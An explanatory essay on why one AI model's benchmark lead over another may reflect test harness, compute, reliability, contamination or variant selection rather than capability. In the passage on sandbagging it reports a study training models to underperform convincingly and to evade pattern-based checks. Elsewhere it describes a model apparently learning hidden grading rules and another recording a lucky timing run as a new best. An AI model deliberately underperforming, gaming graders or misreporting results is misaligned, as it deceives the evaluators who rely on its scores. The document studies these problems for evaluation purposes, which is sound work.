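ARC Prize wants every model to use the same minimal interface, so that differences in score reflect the models rather than the memory features each company has built. The Standard harness gives a model all the information it needs to solve a game. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system able to acquire any skill a human can, should be able to solve the games with only that information.

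The foundation also worries that a score can reflect the insight of the harness's designers. In a variant of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored zero by itself and 97.1 percent in a specially built harness. In another game, it scored zero with or without the harness. ARC Prize also released a harness that replays human solutions and scores 100 percent on all the public games. Test conditions can therefore produce a gap of any size unless testers limit what the harness may contain.

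OpenAI's memory features contain no hints about the games. The company trains its models to work with these features and uses them in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. It argues that a test with these settings best matches real-world use. The human baseline also supports its case, because the human players could remember their own reasoning from one move to the next. The Decoder reports another dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older programming interface that lacked some features, which would make its neutral harness less neutral.

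The choice of harness also affects how people explain a model's failures. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes GPT-5.5 reaching a good idea and then drifting away from it, comparing the game to Tetris, then Frogger, then Pong. ARC Prize attributed this to the model. But a model that loses its reasoning after every move is likely to reopen settled questions, so the harness probably contributed. The harness can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.7 tended to make the opposite mistake and stick to a wrong theory, and Astra later did well in the Standard harness.

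ARC Prize's argument for neutrality is strongest when the models come from different companies, whose memory features differ. It is much weaker for Astra and Sol, which are both OpenAI models and can use the same features. Testing both in the Provider Adapter would therefore be fair, and it would be closer to what customers get.

The Standard harness does have one advantage, because it leaves room for scores to differ. Astra's scores at the six effort settings span 45 points in the Standard harness but only 3 in the Provider Adapter, where they are close to the test ceiling. Since September, ARC Prize has said it will report both results and label them.

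### Time to think

Test-time compute can shift a comparison in the same way, since newer models gained the most from larger budgets in the UK AISI study. Testers can plot each model's score against its compute budget to see the effect on a gap. The vertical distance between the two curves is the newer model's lead at equal budgets, and the horizontal distance is how much more compute the older model needs to reach the same score.

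The published gap is most misleading when testers stop increasing thinking time while the older model's score is still rising. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, scores typically level off as thinking time increases.

Astra's scores at its six effort settings form a rough version of such a curve. In the Standard harness, its score rises by 24 points between medium and maximum effort. If a developer tested a new model at maximum effort and an old one at medium, two equally good models could show a gap of that size. In the Provider Adapter, the curve is almost flat, so the same mismatch would barely change the gap.

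On the Standard harness, Astra unexpectedly scored higher with effort set to none (35.2 percent) than at low effort (17.5 percent). The difference is about twice its standard error, so it may be chance. Alternatively, a model with no private reasoning may do more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

In the Standard harness, maximum effort gave the best score and also the cheapest run, probably because a model that thinks harder about each move needs fewer moves. Runs at the same effort setting can therefore differ considerably in cost. Every Astra run also cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy, so tests of earlier models may not have had the same budget.

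The main issue with o3-preview is the extra computation the unreleased model used. The reference model's score can also be too low, because it often dates from that model's launch and may stay in the tables after testers have found better settings. Sol's 7.8 percent is an example, because the memory features in the newer harness would have helped Sol too.

There isn't always one correct setting for the reference. After Astra's launch, OpenAI changed Sol's score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, from 5.5 to 11.5 percent, TNW reports. The higher score came from a level of reasoning that OpenAI does not offer to Sol's customers. It is a better measure of what Sol can do, but the lower score is more useful for judging what customers gain by switching. The choice barely affects the conclusion here because OpenAI reported 100 percent for Astra, but it would matter a great deal if Astra had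 scored 15 percent.

### Running both systems under both conditions

The remedy is to run each system under each set of conditions, which gives four scores:

| | Conditions 1 | Conditions 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference system | R₁ | R₂ |
| Held-out system | H₁ | H₂ |

The new model's lead is H₁ − R₁ under conditions 1 and H₂ − R₂ under conditions 2. If the two leads are about equal, the effects of the model and the conditions simply add up, and either lead measures the model's contribution. If they differ, the model and the conditions interact:

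interaction = (H₂ − R₂) − (H₁ − R₁)

Three of the four semi-private scores for Astra and Sol are available. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the Standard harness and 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter. Sol scored 7.78 percent in the Standard harness, and ARC Prize's results page lists no Provider Adapter score for it.

OpenAI's experiment on the public set allows a rough guess at the missing score. The memory features raised Sol's score there by 25 points, to 2.9 times what it was without them. If they raised its score on the semi-private set by the same number of points or the same proportion, Sol would score between 22 and 33 percent. Astra's lead in the Provider Adapter would then be about 67 to 77 points, compared with 55 in the Standard harness. On these figures the model accounts for 55 to 77 of the 92 points, and the conditions account for 15 to 37, depending on which harness one uses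 to compare the models.

Which model benefits more from the Provider Adapter also depends on how the gain is measured. Astra would gain more points than Sol, but Sol would gain more in proportion to its score, which would rise by a factor of nearly three or more, while Astra's rose by a factor of 1.6. The test ceiling partly explains this difference, because Astra's score had no room to triple.

When the lead is larger under the more generous conditions, the new model is probably better at using what they provide. That helps anyone who will use the model in the same way, but people who use it without those tools will see less of the advantage. Banwait's paper has some evidence of this kind of dependence. It lists a self-reported score of 95.5 percent on the public games for Claude Opus 5 in an open-source harness called Prime Agent. Banwait adapted the same harness for the competition, which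 allows only openly available models on a single graphics processor, and scored between 0 and 0.27 percent. The games and hardware differed, so the comparison is loose, but the harness clearly did not produce the high score by itself.

A lead that shrinks under the more generous conditions can mean that the harness does something the new model could already do unaided. ARC Prize observed that Astra's notes in the games were unusually precise and compact. The model invented a shorthand for objects, rules and plans. Good notes are a large advantage when everything else is lost after each move, but they matter less when the harness preserves the reasoning. A lead also shrinks when the new model nears the maximum score, so this conclusion requires checking that its score is well below that limit.

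The same change in test conditions can help one model and harm the other. Rodionov had agents work through seven tutorial mazes before the scored maze. The tutorials lowered GPT-5.5's scores at both effort settings, but they raised Sol's at one setting and had small, mixed effects at the other. At the setting where Sol improved, a tester who included the tutorials would find a larger lead for Sol than one who left them out, and neither lead would be correct in general. In such a case, both models' scores with and without the tutorials are more informative than any single figure for the gap.

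The model usually affects scores more than the harness does when both vary across many tasks. Rodionov cites a comparison by Bandel and colleagues of five models in five agent designs on six benchmarks. Among the closed models, the choice of model explained more of the variation in scores than the design did, although the design still made a substantial difference for a given model. This makes test conditions a less likely explanation for a wide lead across many tests. But an average over many tasks is weak evidence about a single test such as ARC-AGI-3, where changing the harness moved Astra's score by at least 36 points.

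Filling all four cells takes access and money. Only the developer and its chosen testers can run the unreleased model, and each of ARC Prize's Astra runs cost between $17,000 and $50,000. The released model is already on sale and ARC Prize has published the code for its tests, so outsiders can at least run that model in both harnesses on the public games.

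## Does further training raise what a model can do, or how reliably it does it?

If the unreleased model still scores much higher when both models take the test under the same conditions, its extra training may have enabled it to answer questions it couldn't answer before, or to answer reliably those it used to get right only occasionally. Either change raises a score based on one attempt per question. If only reliability has improved, a user who can check answers may get many of the same results from the released model by trying several times.

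*Reachability Is Not Realization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a question "realized" if the model answers it correctly by default, and "reachable" if a stated search, such as 200 attempts, finds a correct answer. Reachability is one way to measure a capability ceiling, where the number of attempts is the elicitation effort.

### Counting attempts

The usual measure of reach is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

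pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a question in 10 percent of its tries has an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9^20) of solving it at least once in 20 tries, a measure called pass@20. If training raises the success rate per try to 70 percent, the single-attempt score on that question rises by 60 points, but pass@20 rises by only 12. The model could already usually find the answer within 20 tries, so the training may have made it more reliable without expanding what it can solve.

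Testers don't know p, so they run n attempts, count the c correct ones and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible selections of k attempts that contain no success. With 2 successes in 20 attempts, pass@5 comes to 45 percent. Averaging over the questions gives the score for the test.

A model's average score on single attempts doesn't show how many of the questions it can solve or how reliably it solves them. A model that scores 10 percent may always solve the same tenth of the questions and never the rest, or it may have a 10 percent chance of solving each question. Its pass@20, the share of questions it solves at least once in 20 attempts, would be 10 percent in the first case and 88 percent in the second.

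A model that fails a question many times may still be able to solve it. If it solves a question once in a thousand tries, it has a 77 percent chance of failing 256 tries in a row. More attempts also give a model more chances to guess the right answer through faulty reasoning.

### Does reinforcement learning add reach?

Much recent training uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems that a program can check, such as mathematics with known answers or code with tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after such training. Its mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and LLaMA-3.1-8B. It also tested models on programming and on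 problems with images.

The trained models did better on the first attempt than the base models, which are the versions before this training. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and generally overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. Over 450 training steps, its single-attempt score rose from 10.2 to 28.3 percent, while pass@256 fell from 69.1 to 63.9 percent. That fall is a little over twice its standard error, even if one treats the two scores as unpaired. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the same base model solved 23 at least once. A version that another team had trained with reinforcement learning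 solved 19, all among those 23.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had answered 25 of these problems correctly, and for 24 of those 25 it had produced at least one sound solution.

Reinforcement learning did not always reduce reach, however. On MATH500, models trained with six different methods all had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model, at 96.4 to 97.4 percent against 96.2, though the base model was already close to the test ceiling. On the 821 competition problems, three of the six scored slightly higher than the base model and three slightly lower. The loss became clear only in the longer training run.

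In ProRL (2025), Liu and colleagues argued that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead at large k (many attempts per problem), according to the summary in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026). Liu's team trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters, using several techniques to keep it exploring different solutions.

In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) gave ProRL's base and trained models at least 1,024 attempts at each of 3,404 questions. Four of the paper's eight authors had also worked on ProRL. The first ProRL model solved 36 questions that the base model never solved, but failed on 163 that the base model could solve. The second gained 48 and lost 175. If these changes were due only to chance, gains and losses would be about equal.

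ProRL expanded what the model could do on some tasks. On three kinds of puzzle, the trained model stayed ahead of the original up to the largest number of attempts that Wu and colleagues plotted. On other puzzles, a higher first-try score did not mean that the trained model could solve more of them. Training raised first-try success on one set of graph-coloring puzzles from 12 to 96 percent, yet both models solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the trained model scored 28 percent on the first attempt and the original scored 4 percent, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model scored 30 percent and the original 40 percent.

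The losses were much smaller for larger models. After further training, one with 14 billion parameters could solve 16 questions it previously couldn't and could no longer solve 23 that it previously could, a difference that chance could easily produce. Today's largest commercial models may therefore not lose the ability to solve some questions, as a model with 1.5 billion parameters did.

### Results from 2026

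Li and colleagues used up to 400 attempts per question. In five of their six matched evaluations, the default score rose while the share of reachable questions stayed flat or fell. DAPO-32B, which is Qwen2.5-32B after reinforcement learning, changed the most. On DART-Math, a set of mathematics problems, its default score rose by 14.7 points and its share of reachable questions fell by 13.3 points. Raising the limit from 200 to 400 attempts didn't recover the lost questions.

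The table gives some of these results beside those of Yue and colleagues. OLMo is a family of open models. The last row shows supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions.

| Model and training | Test | Single-attempt or default score | At least one success | Attempts | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | 821 competition problems | 10.2 → 28.3% | 69.1 → 63.9% | 256 | Yue and colleagues |
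| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning (DAPO) | DART-Math | 55.0 → 69.7% | 96.0 → 82.7% | 200 | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reinforcement learning (SimpleRL) | DART-Math | 68.3 → 80.3% | 94.0 → 93.3% | 200 | Li and colleagues |
| OLMo, reinforcement learning on mathematics | DART-Math | 12.7 → 25.3% | 74.0 → 60.7% | 64 | Li and colleagues |
| OLMo, supervised fine-tuning | DART-Math | 12.7 → 62.0% | 74.0 → 82.0% | 64 | Li and colleagues |

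DAPO-32B's gain in default score is slightly larger than Mythos Preview's 13.1-point lead over Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, so a lead of that size could arise without any increase in what the model can do.

In the four cleanest comparisons, which covered DAPO and SimpleRL on two tests, the base model could already solve every question that the trained model newly answered by default. Most of the newly answered questions were ones that the base model often got right. The trained models answered 85 to 92 percent of the questions that the base model had missed by default but solved in more than 35 percent of its attempts. Part of the improvement depended on the prompt. When the researchers used the base model's prompt for both models on GSM8K, the share of previously missed questions that the trained model answered fell from 46 to 19 percent.

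*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the lost questions to problems that the base model solves only rarely. In its simplified mathematical model, training can settle on a wrong approach before a correct one has appeared. The risk is considerable at typical settings. If a model solves a problem in 1 percent of tries and training samples eight answers, all eight will be wrong 92 percent of the time, and nothing in that batch will reinforce the correct approach.

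Other experiments show that reinforcement learning can somewhat expand the range of problems a model can solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model became able to solve some of them during training, but it increasingly lost the ability to solve others. The unchanged base model would also have solved a few by luck in another 256 attempts, so not every newly solved problem is a real gain. The paper also found that updating the model only on the hardest problems raised its pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

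Outside help can also expand the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, provides guidance from a teacher on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Yue and colleagues found a similar benefit from distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning. One 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored well above its base model at every number of attempts they plotted.

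Evidence on agents is thin but more favorable to reinforcement learning. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search tool. Their measure, pass@(k,T), allows k attempts at a question, with up to T rounds of searching in each. The limit on rounds matters because some questions require searches in sequence. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality, and it can't do that by repeating a one-search attempt.

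With 64 attempts of up to five rounds each, the base model could answer 77 of 100 such questions and the trained model 81. The trained model answered five that the base model could not, and failed one that the base model could answer. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22 percent of the time. On 100 mathematics problems that were not part of the training, the trained model gained three and lost three, which gives a rough idea of how much the set of problems a model can solve changes anyway.

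Zhai and colleagues also trained a copy of the model to imitate expert searches on the same 200 training problems, and its reach fell to 73. The reinforcement-trained model solved nine questions that this copy missed and missed one that the copy solved, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The copy averaged only 15 different search sequences in 64 attempts, compared with 40 for the base model. Supervised fine-tuning reduced reach here but increased it for OLMo, so the result depends on the demonstrations as well as the kind of training.

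Outsiders seldom know what mix of training an unreleased commercial model received, so this evidence leaves both explanations open. Running the released model many times on the questions it missed would show how much of the new model's lead comes from questions the released model can already answer some of the time.

### Reliability as a capability

For many purposes, reliability is the capability that matters. If a person asks a medical question once and gets a wrong answer, it doesn't help them that the model would have answered correctly at least once in 200 replies.

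Finding that correct reply is often the hard part. Li and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer 150 GSM8K questions eight times each. The model's default score was 13.3 percent. At least one of the eight answers was right for 44.7 percent of the questions, but someone who didn't already know the answers and chose the most common one each time would have scored only 18.7 percent.

When a user can easily check each attempt, repeated attempts with the released model may work almost as well as a single attempt with the unreleased one, though they use more computation. For example, a programmer can run tests on code, and an attacker can see whether an exploit works. A safety evaluator should therefore consider what a model can do over repeated attempts, even when its default score is low.

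On long tasks, the distinction between reliability and reach starts to break down. If a task has n steps, the model must get every step right, and each succeeds independently with probability s, then

P(whole task) = s^n

Suppose a task consists of ten questions like the one in the first example. A model that answers each question correctly 10 percent of the time would complete the whole task once in ten billion attempts. At 70 percent, it would succeed about once in 35. Training that only made the model more reliable on each question would therefore make the whole task feasible in practice.

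The effect is also large for models that rarely make mistakes. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has a 50 percent chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.5 percent, it has the same chance of completing a 138-step task. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task the model completes half the time, and METR's time horizon measures this kind of length.

The formula assumes that one error ruins the task. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better than the formula predicts, while one that repeats the same misunderstanding may do worse. The experiment by Zhai and colleagues also doesn't show reliability building up as the formula describes. With one attempt, their trained agent scored 33.5 percent on the two-step questions, slightly below the base model's 36.3, and pulled ahead only after about four attempts.

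Reliability is therefore a good reason to call the new model more capable, particularly for long work without supervision. But the released model may still have the underlying skill. On short tasks whose answers are easy to check, it may be able to produce most of the same solutions.

### Testing for hidden abilities

Repeated sampling can also miss an ability that a model has. Li and colleagues studied cases where a model ranked the correct multiple-choice option first when scoring the options but gave a wrong answer when it had to write one. In six such cases, switching off a single block inside the model fixed 68 to 92 percent of the failures they tested. These failures appeared in only 27 of 284 combinations of model and task, but they show that a wrong answer doesn't always come from missing knowledge.

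Developers often use fine-tuning to look for abilities that prompts fail to bring out. To test how well this works, researchers need a model that they know has such an ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models like this for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained each one to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. They then tried to recover the strong performance without the password.

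For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, probably because each answer carries less information. Training on one subject often restored performance on others, even when the researchers had used a different password for each.

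Recovery was weaker without good demonstrations. Training on answers from a less capable model left performance below the level the password unlocked. Reinforcement learning usually worked if the locked model sometimes produced a good answer by itself. It did badly on mathematics when the locked model imitated a model that almost never solved the problems, because there were few successes to reinforce.

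The same method could help explain an unreleased model's lead. If fine-tuning on a handful of demonstrations brings the released model close to the new one's score, the released model probably had most of the ability already. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the demonstrations may have been poor. Very large amounts of fine-tuning can teach a new skill, so an improvement is good evidence of existing ability only if it took little fine-tuning.

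Password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models whose abilities are hidden for other reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to follow a simple rule, and the models had learned the strong behavior only recently. In a small experiment with models locked from the start of their training, recovering that behavior took two to four times as much data.

### Low scores on purpose

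A model is *sandbagging* when it deliberately scores below its ability. Sandbagging would exaggerate the unreleased model's lead if the released model did it, and understate the lead if the unreleased model did.

*Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (2026) reports an attempt to build models that underperform convincingly. The researchers used a weaker model as the teacher to train an adjustable add-on that controls the main model's score. The add-on hit new target scores accurately, but a setting that worked on one benchmark did not carry over to others.

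The errors often revealed how the model was lowering its score. On multiple-choice tests, it mainly favored particular answer positions, which shuffling the answer options helped to expose. A weaker model gets a different mix of easy and hard questions wrong. On tasks that required tools, however, the Qwen models failed in ways much closer to those of a weaker model.

Checks based on such patterns worked only when the model's designer had not tried to evade them. The researchers also trained these models to score low, as Greenblatt and colleagues had done with theirs, so neither experiment is evidence that any released model sandbags on its own.

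## How can a score rise on one battery without a matching gain elsewhere?

If a model can solve more problems, or solve them more reliably, its score should also rise on new questions of the same kind. Other gains are limited to the test that produced them. The model may have seen the answers or practised that style of question. Its developer may have tested several versions and picked one that scored highest by luck. The model may also have tricked the scoring program or learned to repeat the test's mistakes.

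Any of these causes widens a gap only if it helps the new model more than the old one. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested two models on 89 programming tasks and on altered versions of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8 to 62.5 percent. Each model lost 13 to 16 points, but Kimi's lead shrank only from 8.0 points to 5.5. Part of the loss may have occurred because the altered tasks were harder.

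### Seeing the test in advance

Contamination usually starts when a benchmark's creators put the questions and answers online. Other sites copy them, and a developer collecting training text from the web picks up the copies. During training, the model learns to predict that text like any other. When a tester later gives it one of the questions, the model can repeat the memorized answer without working it out.

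Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, tested how much memorization alone can raise scores. They used three versions of BART, an old and very small language model, with 23, 69 and 139 million parameters. They trained each version on the public test items from nine of the ten tests in HELM Lite, a benchmark collection from Stanford, and held out the tenth.

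The two larger BART models beat the leaderboard's best model on all nine tests they had seen. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the 69-million-parameter version scored 88.5 percent, against 80.9 for the leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smallest version beat the leaders on every seen test except MATH, a set of competition problems. On the unseen test, OpenBookQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 97.2 percent and all three BART models scored zero. Guessing would have scored about 25 percent, since each question has four options. The paper's text instead gives the 69-million-parameter version 6.8 percent on unseen material, which is still far below its MMLU score.

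*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) argues that when two models are far apart in overall competence, it is often reasonable to treat a large and consistent benchmark gap as a difference in capability. The BART models show how misleading this can be when someone has optimized a model for the benchmark. But they are an extreme case, since they had no other skill to rely on. The experiment doesn't estimate how much contamination adds to the score of a model that could have answered many of the questions without it.

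*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* comes closer to answering that question. The researchers gave four public base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96 percent of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including a typo in one. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question, any answer options and the reference answer all matched the original.

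They then marked every leaked item wrong and recalculated the scores. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, dropping it from first to last among the four models. Two of the others lost only 1.3 and 1.5 points.

The 16.6-point fall overstates what ERNIE gained from the leaked items, because the model would have answered some of them correctly without having seen them. The published figures also allow a comparison between the items that ERNIE recited and those it did not.

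| Test | Share of items recited | Score on recited items | Score on the other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100% | 100% (6 items) |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 92% | 86% |

ERNIE did almost as well on the items it never recited. Either it could have solved most of the leaked items without having memorized them, or it had also memorized many of the others and the probe missed them. The table doesn't show which, so contamination may account for anything from a small part of ERNIE's score to most of it.

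Terminal-Bench 4.0 grades command-line work with tests that the model can't see. On nine of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated a rule from the hidden tests that was in neither the instructions nor anything it had read. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one. When the researchers steered the models into listing their instructions, K3.1 Pro included hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks and K3 on 6.

An automatic judge made these counts, and a model could guess some of the rules from general knowledge. In one task, K3.1 Pro listed the permitted range of each voice in a four-part harmony, but standard ranges appear in music textbooks. Guessing explains less well a result in an earlier report by Schaeffer and Räuker, in which K3.1 kept following a hidden rule after the task file was edited to contradict it. If its predecessor had not learned such rules, part of the newer model's lead on those tasks comes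 from having learned how the test marks them.

### Practising the task format

A model can also improve on a test by training on many similar items, without seeing any from the test itself. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) named this practice and measured its effect. The paper doesn't regard it as cheating, since developers have good reasons to train models on answering questions. But they do so to different degrees, which distorts comparisons.

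The three researchers tested 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after it, because technical reports from about that time begin to describe adding question-and-answer material to pretraining. Then they fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

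A is a model's accuracy and C is the amount of computation used in its pretraining. Below the threshold c, the model scores r, the rate for random guessing. Above it, accuracy rises with the logarithm of computation at a rate of α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and ε is random error. If a newer and an older model used the same pretraining computation, subtracting the older model's score from the newer one's leaves only θ and random error. So θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal computation.

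The difference was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Developers appeared to have become much better at using computation to improve models' knowledge and mathematical skill.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and θ fell to a statistically insignificant 0.5 points on both tests. The newer models' advantage had come mainly from practice that the older ones could also be given.

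Two further experiments support this reading. When the researchers fine-tuned only some of the older models, those models outscored the rest by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, much like the advantage of newer models. Giving all the models the same fine-tuning removed this advantage.

The other experiment changed the format of two tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. Normally, the tester checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. Newer models had no significant advantage in that format. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models had an advantage of 11 to 12 points on the same questions. Memorized answers would have helped in the usual format too, so the newer models were probably just better at multiple choice.

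These were base models from 2024 or earlier, and every current commercial model has had plenty of training on multiple-choice questions. Today, models are more likely to differ in how much training they have had on newer kinds of test, such as long command-line tasks in a particular harness.

Later work tested the idea on models trained for reasoning. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) aims to give every model equal practice without having to choose the practice material, because that choice alone changed one small model's MATH500 score by more than 16 points. Each model first practises on a single question with a known answer to learn the format. It then answers the test's own questions many times, without being shown the correct answers, and reinforcement learning rewards the answer it gives most often to each question.

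Before this practice, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led their base model by an average of 27 points in published results. Afterwards the lead almost disappeared. Some of the 27 points may have come from differences in test conditions, since the scores came from different papers. To check for overfitting to the test questions, Wang and Heckel had the models practise on half of one test and measured their performance on the other half. The results were nearly the same.

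The second step also makes a model more consistent, so that it almost always answers correctly the questions it usually got right before. The vanished lead may therefore have come from reliability as well as familiarity with the format. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's written reasoning, kept its advantage after the practice. That fits the earlier finding by Yue and colleagues that distillation can expand what a model can solve.

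Training a model on material similar to one test can raise its score on that test without raising its score on another. Chatbot Arena is a website where people enter a question, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on data containing 0, 30 and 70 percent Arena material. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. As the share of Arena material increased, the win rate against Llama-3.1-8B rose from 23.5 to 42.7 and then 49.9 percent. On MMLU, the same three versions scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent.

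LMArena, the company that runs the Arena, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, and that the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. This objection fairly limits the claim about the Arena, but the experiment still shows a large gain on one test with no gain on another.

Coaching also weakens what a person's IQ score predicts, as the research that Fodor draws on found, and a simple model shows why. Suppose a test would measure a skill perfectly if nobody prepared, and coaching then adds points that have nothing to do with the skill. The correlation between score and skill becomes

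correlation = σ_skill / √(σ_skill² + σ_coaching²)

where each σ is a standard deviation across the people tested. If skill varies by 15 points and everyone gains the same amount from coaching, σ_coaching is zero and the correlation stays at 1. All the scores are inflated, but they still rank people correctly. If the gains from coaching vary by 8 points, the correlation falls to 15/17, or 0.88. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rely on the same principle when they coach every model instead of trying to stop developers from coaching any.

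### Choosing the best of many variants

Developers often finish with several versions of a model that differ in their last stages of training. If they test all of them and publish only the best score, luck pushes that score upward even if no version is better than the others.

Suppose the versions' scores are spread around their mean in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of n scores is then expected to be

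best = mean + kₙ × σ

where kₙ is about 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. With ten versions and a spread of 2 points, the best score is expected to be 1.54 × 2, or about 3 points, above the mean. Going from ten versions to fifty adds only another 1.4 points.

Whether those 3 points are real depends on what causes the spread. If all the versions are equally good, the advantage is luck and disappears when the developer tests the chosen version again on new questions. If the versions truly differ, the chosen one probably is better. In general, the part expected to last is

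lasting share = σ_true² / (σ_true² + σ_luck²)

If half of the variance comes from true differences, about 1.5 of the 3 points would remain.

This kind of selection is a poor explanation for a very wide margin, because a developer would need to test billions of versions to produce a 13-point lead from a spread of 2 points. But it can easily decide which model ranks higher when scores are close, as the dispute over Chatbot Arena shows.

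The Arena turns votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64 percent of their comparisons. Singh and colleagues found that some companies could privately test many unreleased versions there and publish only the one they preferred. They counted 27 such versions from Meta in the run-up to the Llama 4 release in 2025. They also submitted the same model twice under different names, and it received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

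LMArena replied that the two identical entries had overlapping margins of error, so their ratings differed only by ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who submits several versions and keeps the highest rating is exploiting that noise.

The more important disagreement is over the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it, and their paper gives two inconsistent figures, a gain of about 100 rating points from 10 versions and one of about 50 from 20. LMArena pointed out that the result depends on a spread the researchers had chosen. It calculated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each gives a boost of about 11 points.

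Under the formula above, an 11-point boost from 50 versions implies a spread of about 5 rating points, roughly the noise expected from 3,000 votes. A 100-point boost from 10 versions implies a spread of 65, which is far too large to be noise. Versions that varied that much would have to differ in quality, so choosing the best one would be a real improvement, at least for Arena voters. The boost from luck alone is therefore probably closer to LMArena's estimate of 11 points, a lead that corresponds to winning less than 52 percent of comparisons.

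New votes cast after a model's release remove the luck from its pre-release score. Under a September 2025 policy, LMArena (2025) marks a rating as preliminary if people voted while the model was still unreleased, and keeps that label until enough new votes arrive after release.

A developer can go further and choose a different version for each test. The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 team had done this and that the results "were fudged a little bit". In the example with ten versions, every published score could then be about 3 points too high, and no single model would have achieved them all.

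A model can also select the lucky results itself. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview had been speeding up a piece of code and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on code it had not changed. It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded one run of 7.473 as a new best, a 1.4 percent gain that came from repeated tries and luck.

Some evidence suggests that selection and targeted training don't distort published scores very much overall. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues compared capability estimates based on benchmarks that leading developers report with estimates based on other benchmarks. They found differences not much larger than those from splitting the benchmarks at random. However, they counted a benchmark as a target if any leading developer had reported a score on it even once. A check that broad could easily miss one developer's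 preparation for one test.

### Exploiting the scorer

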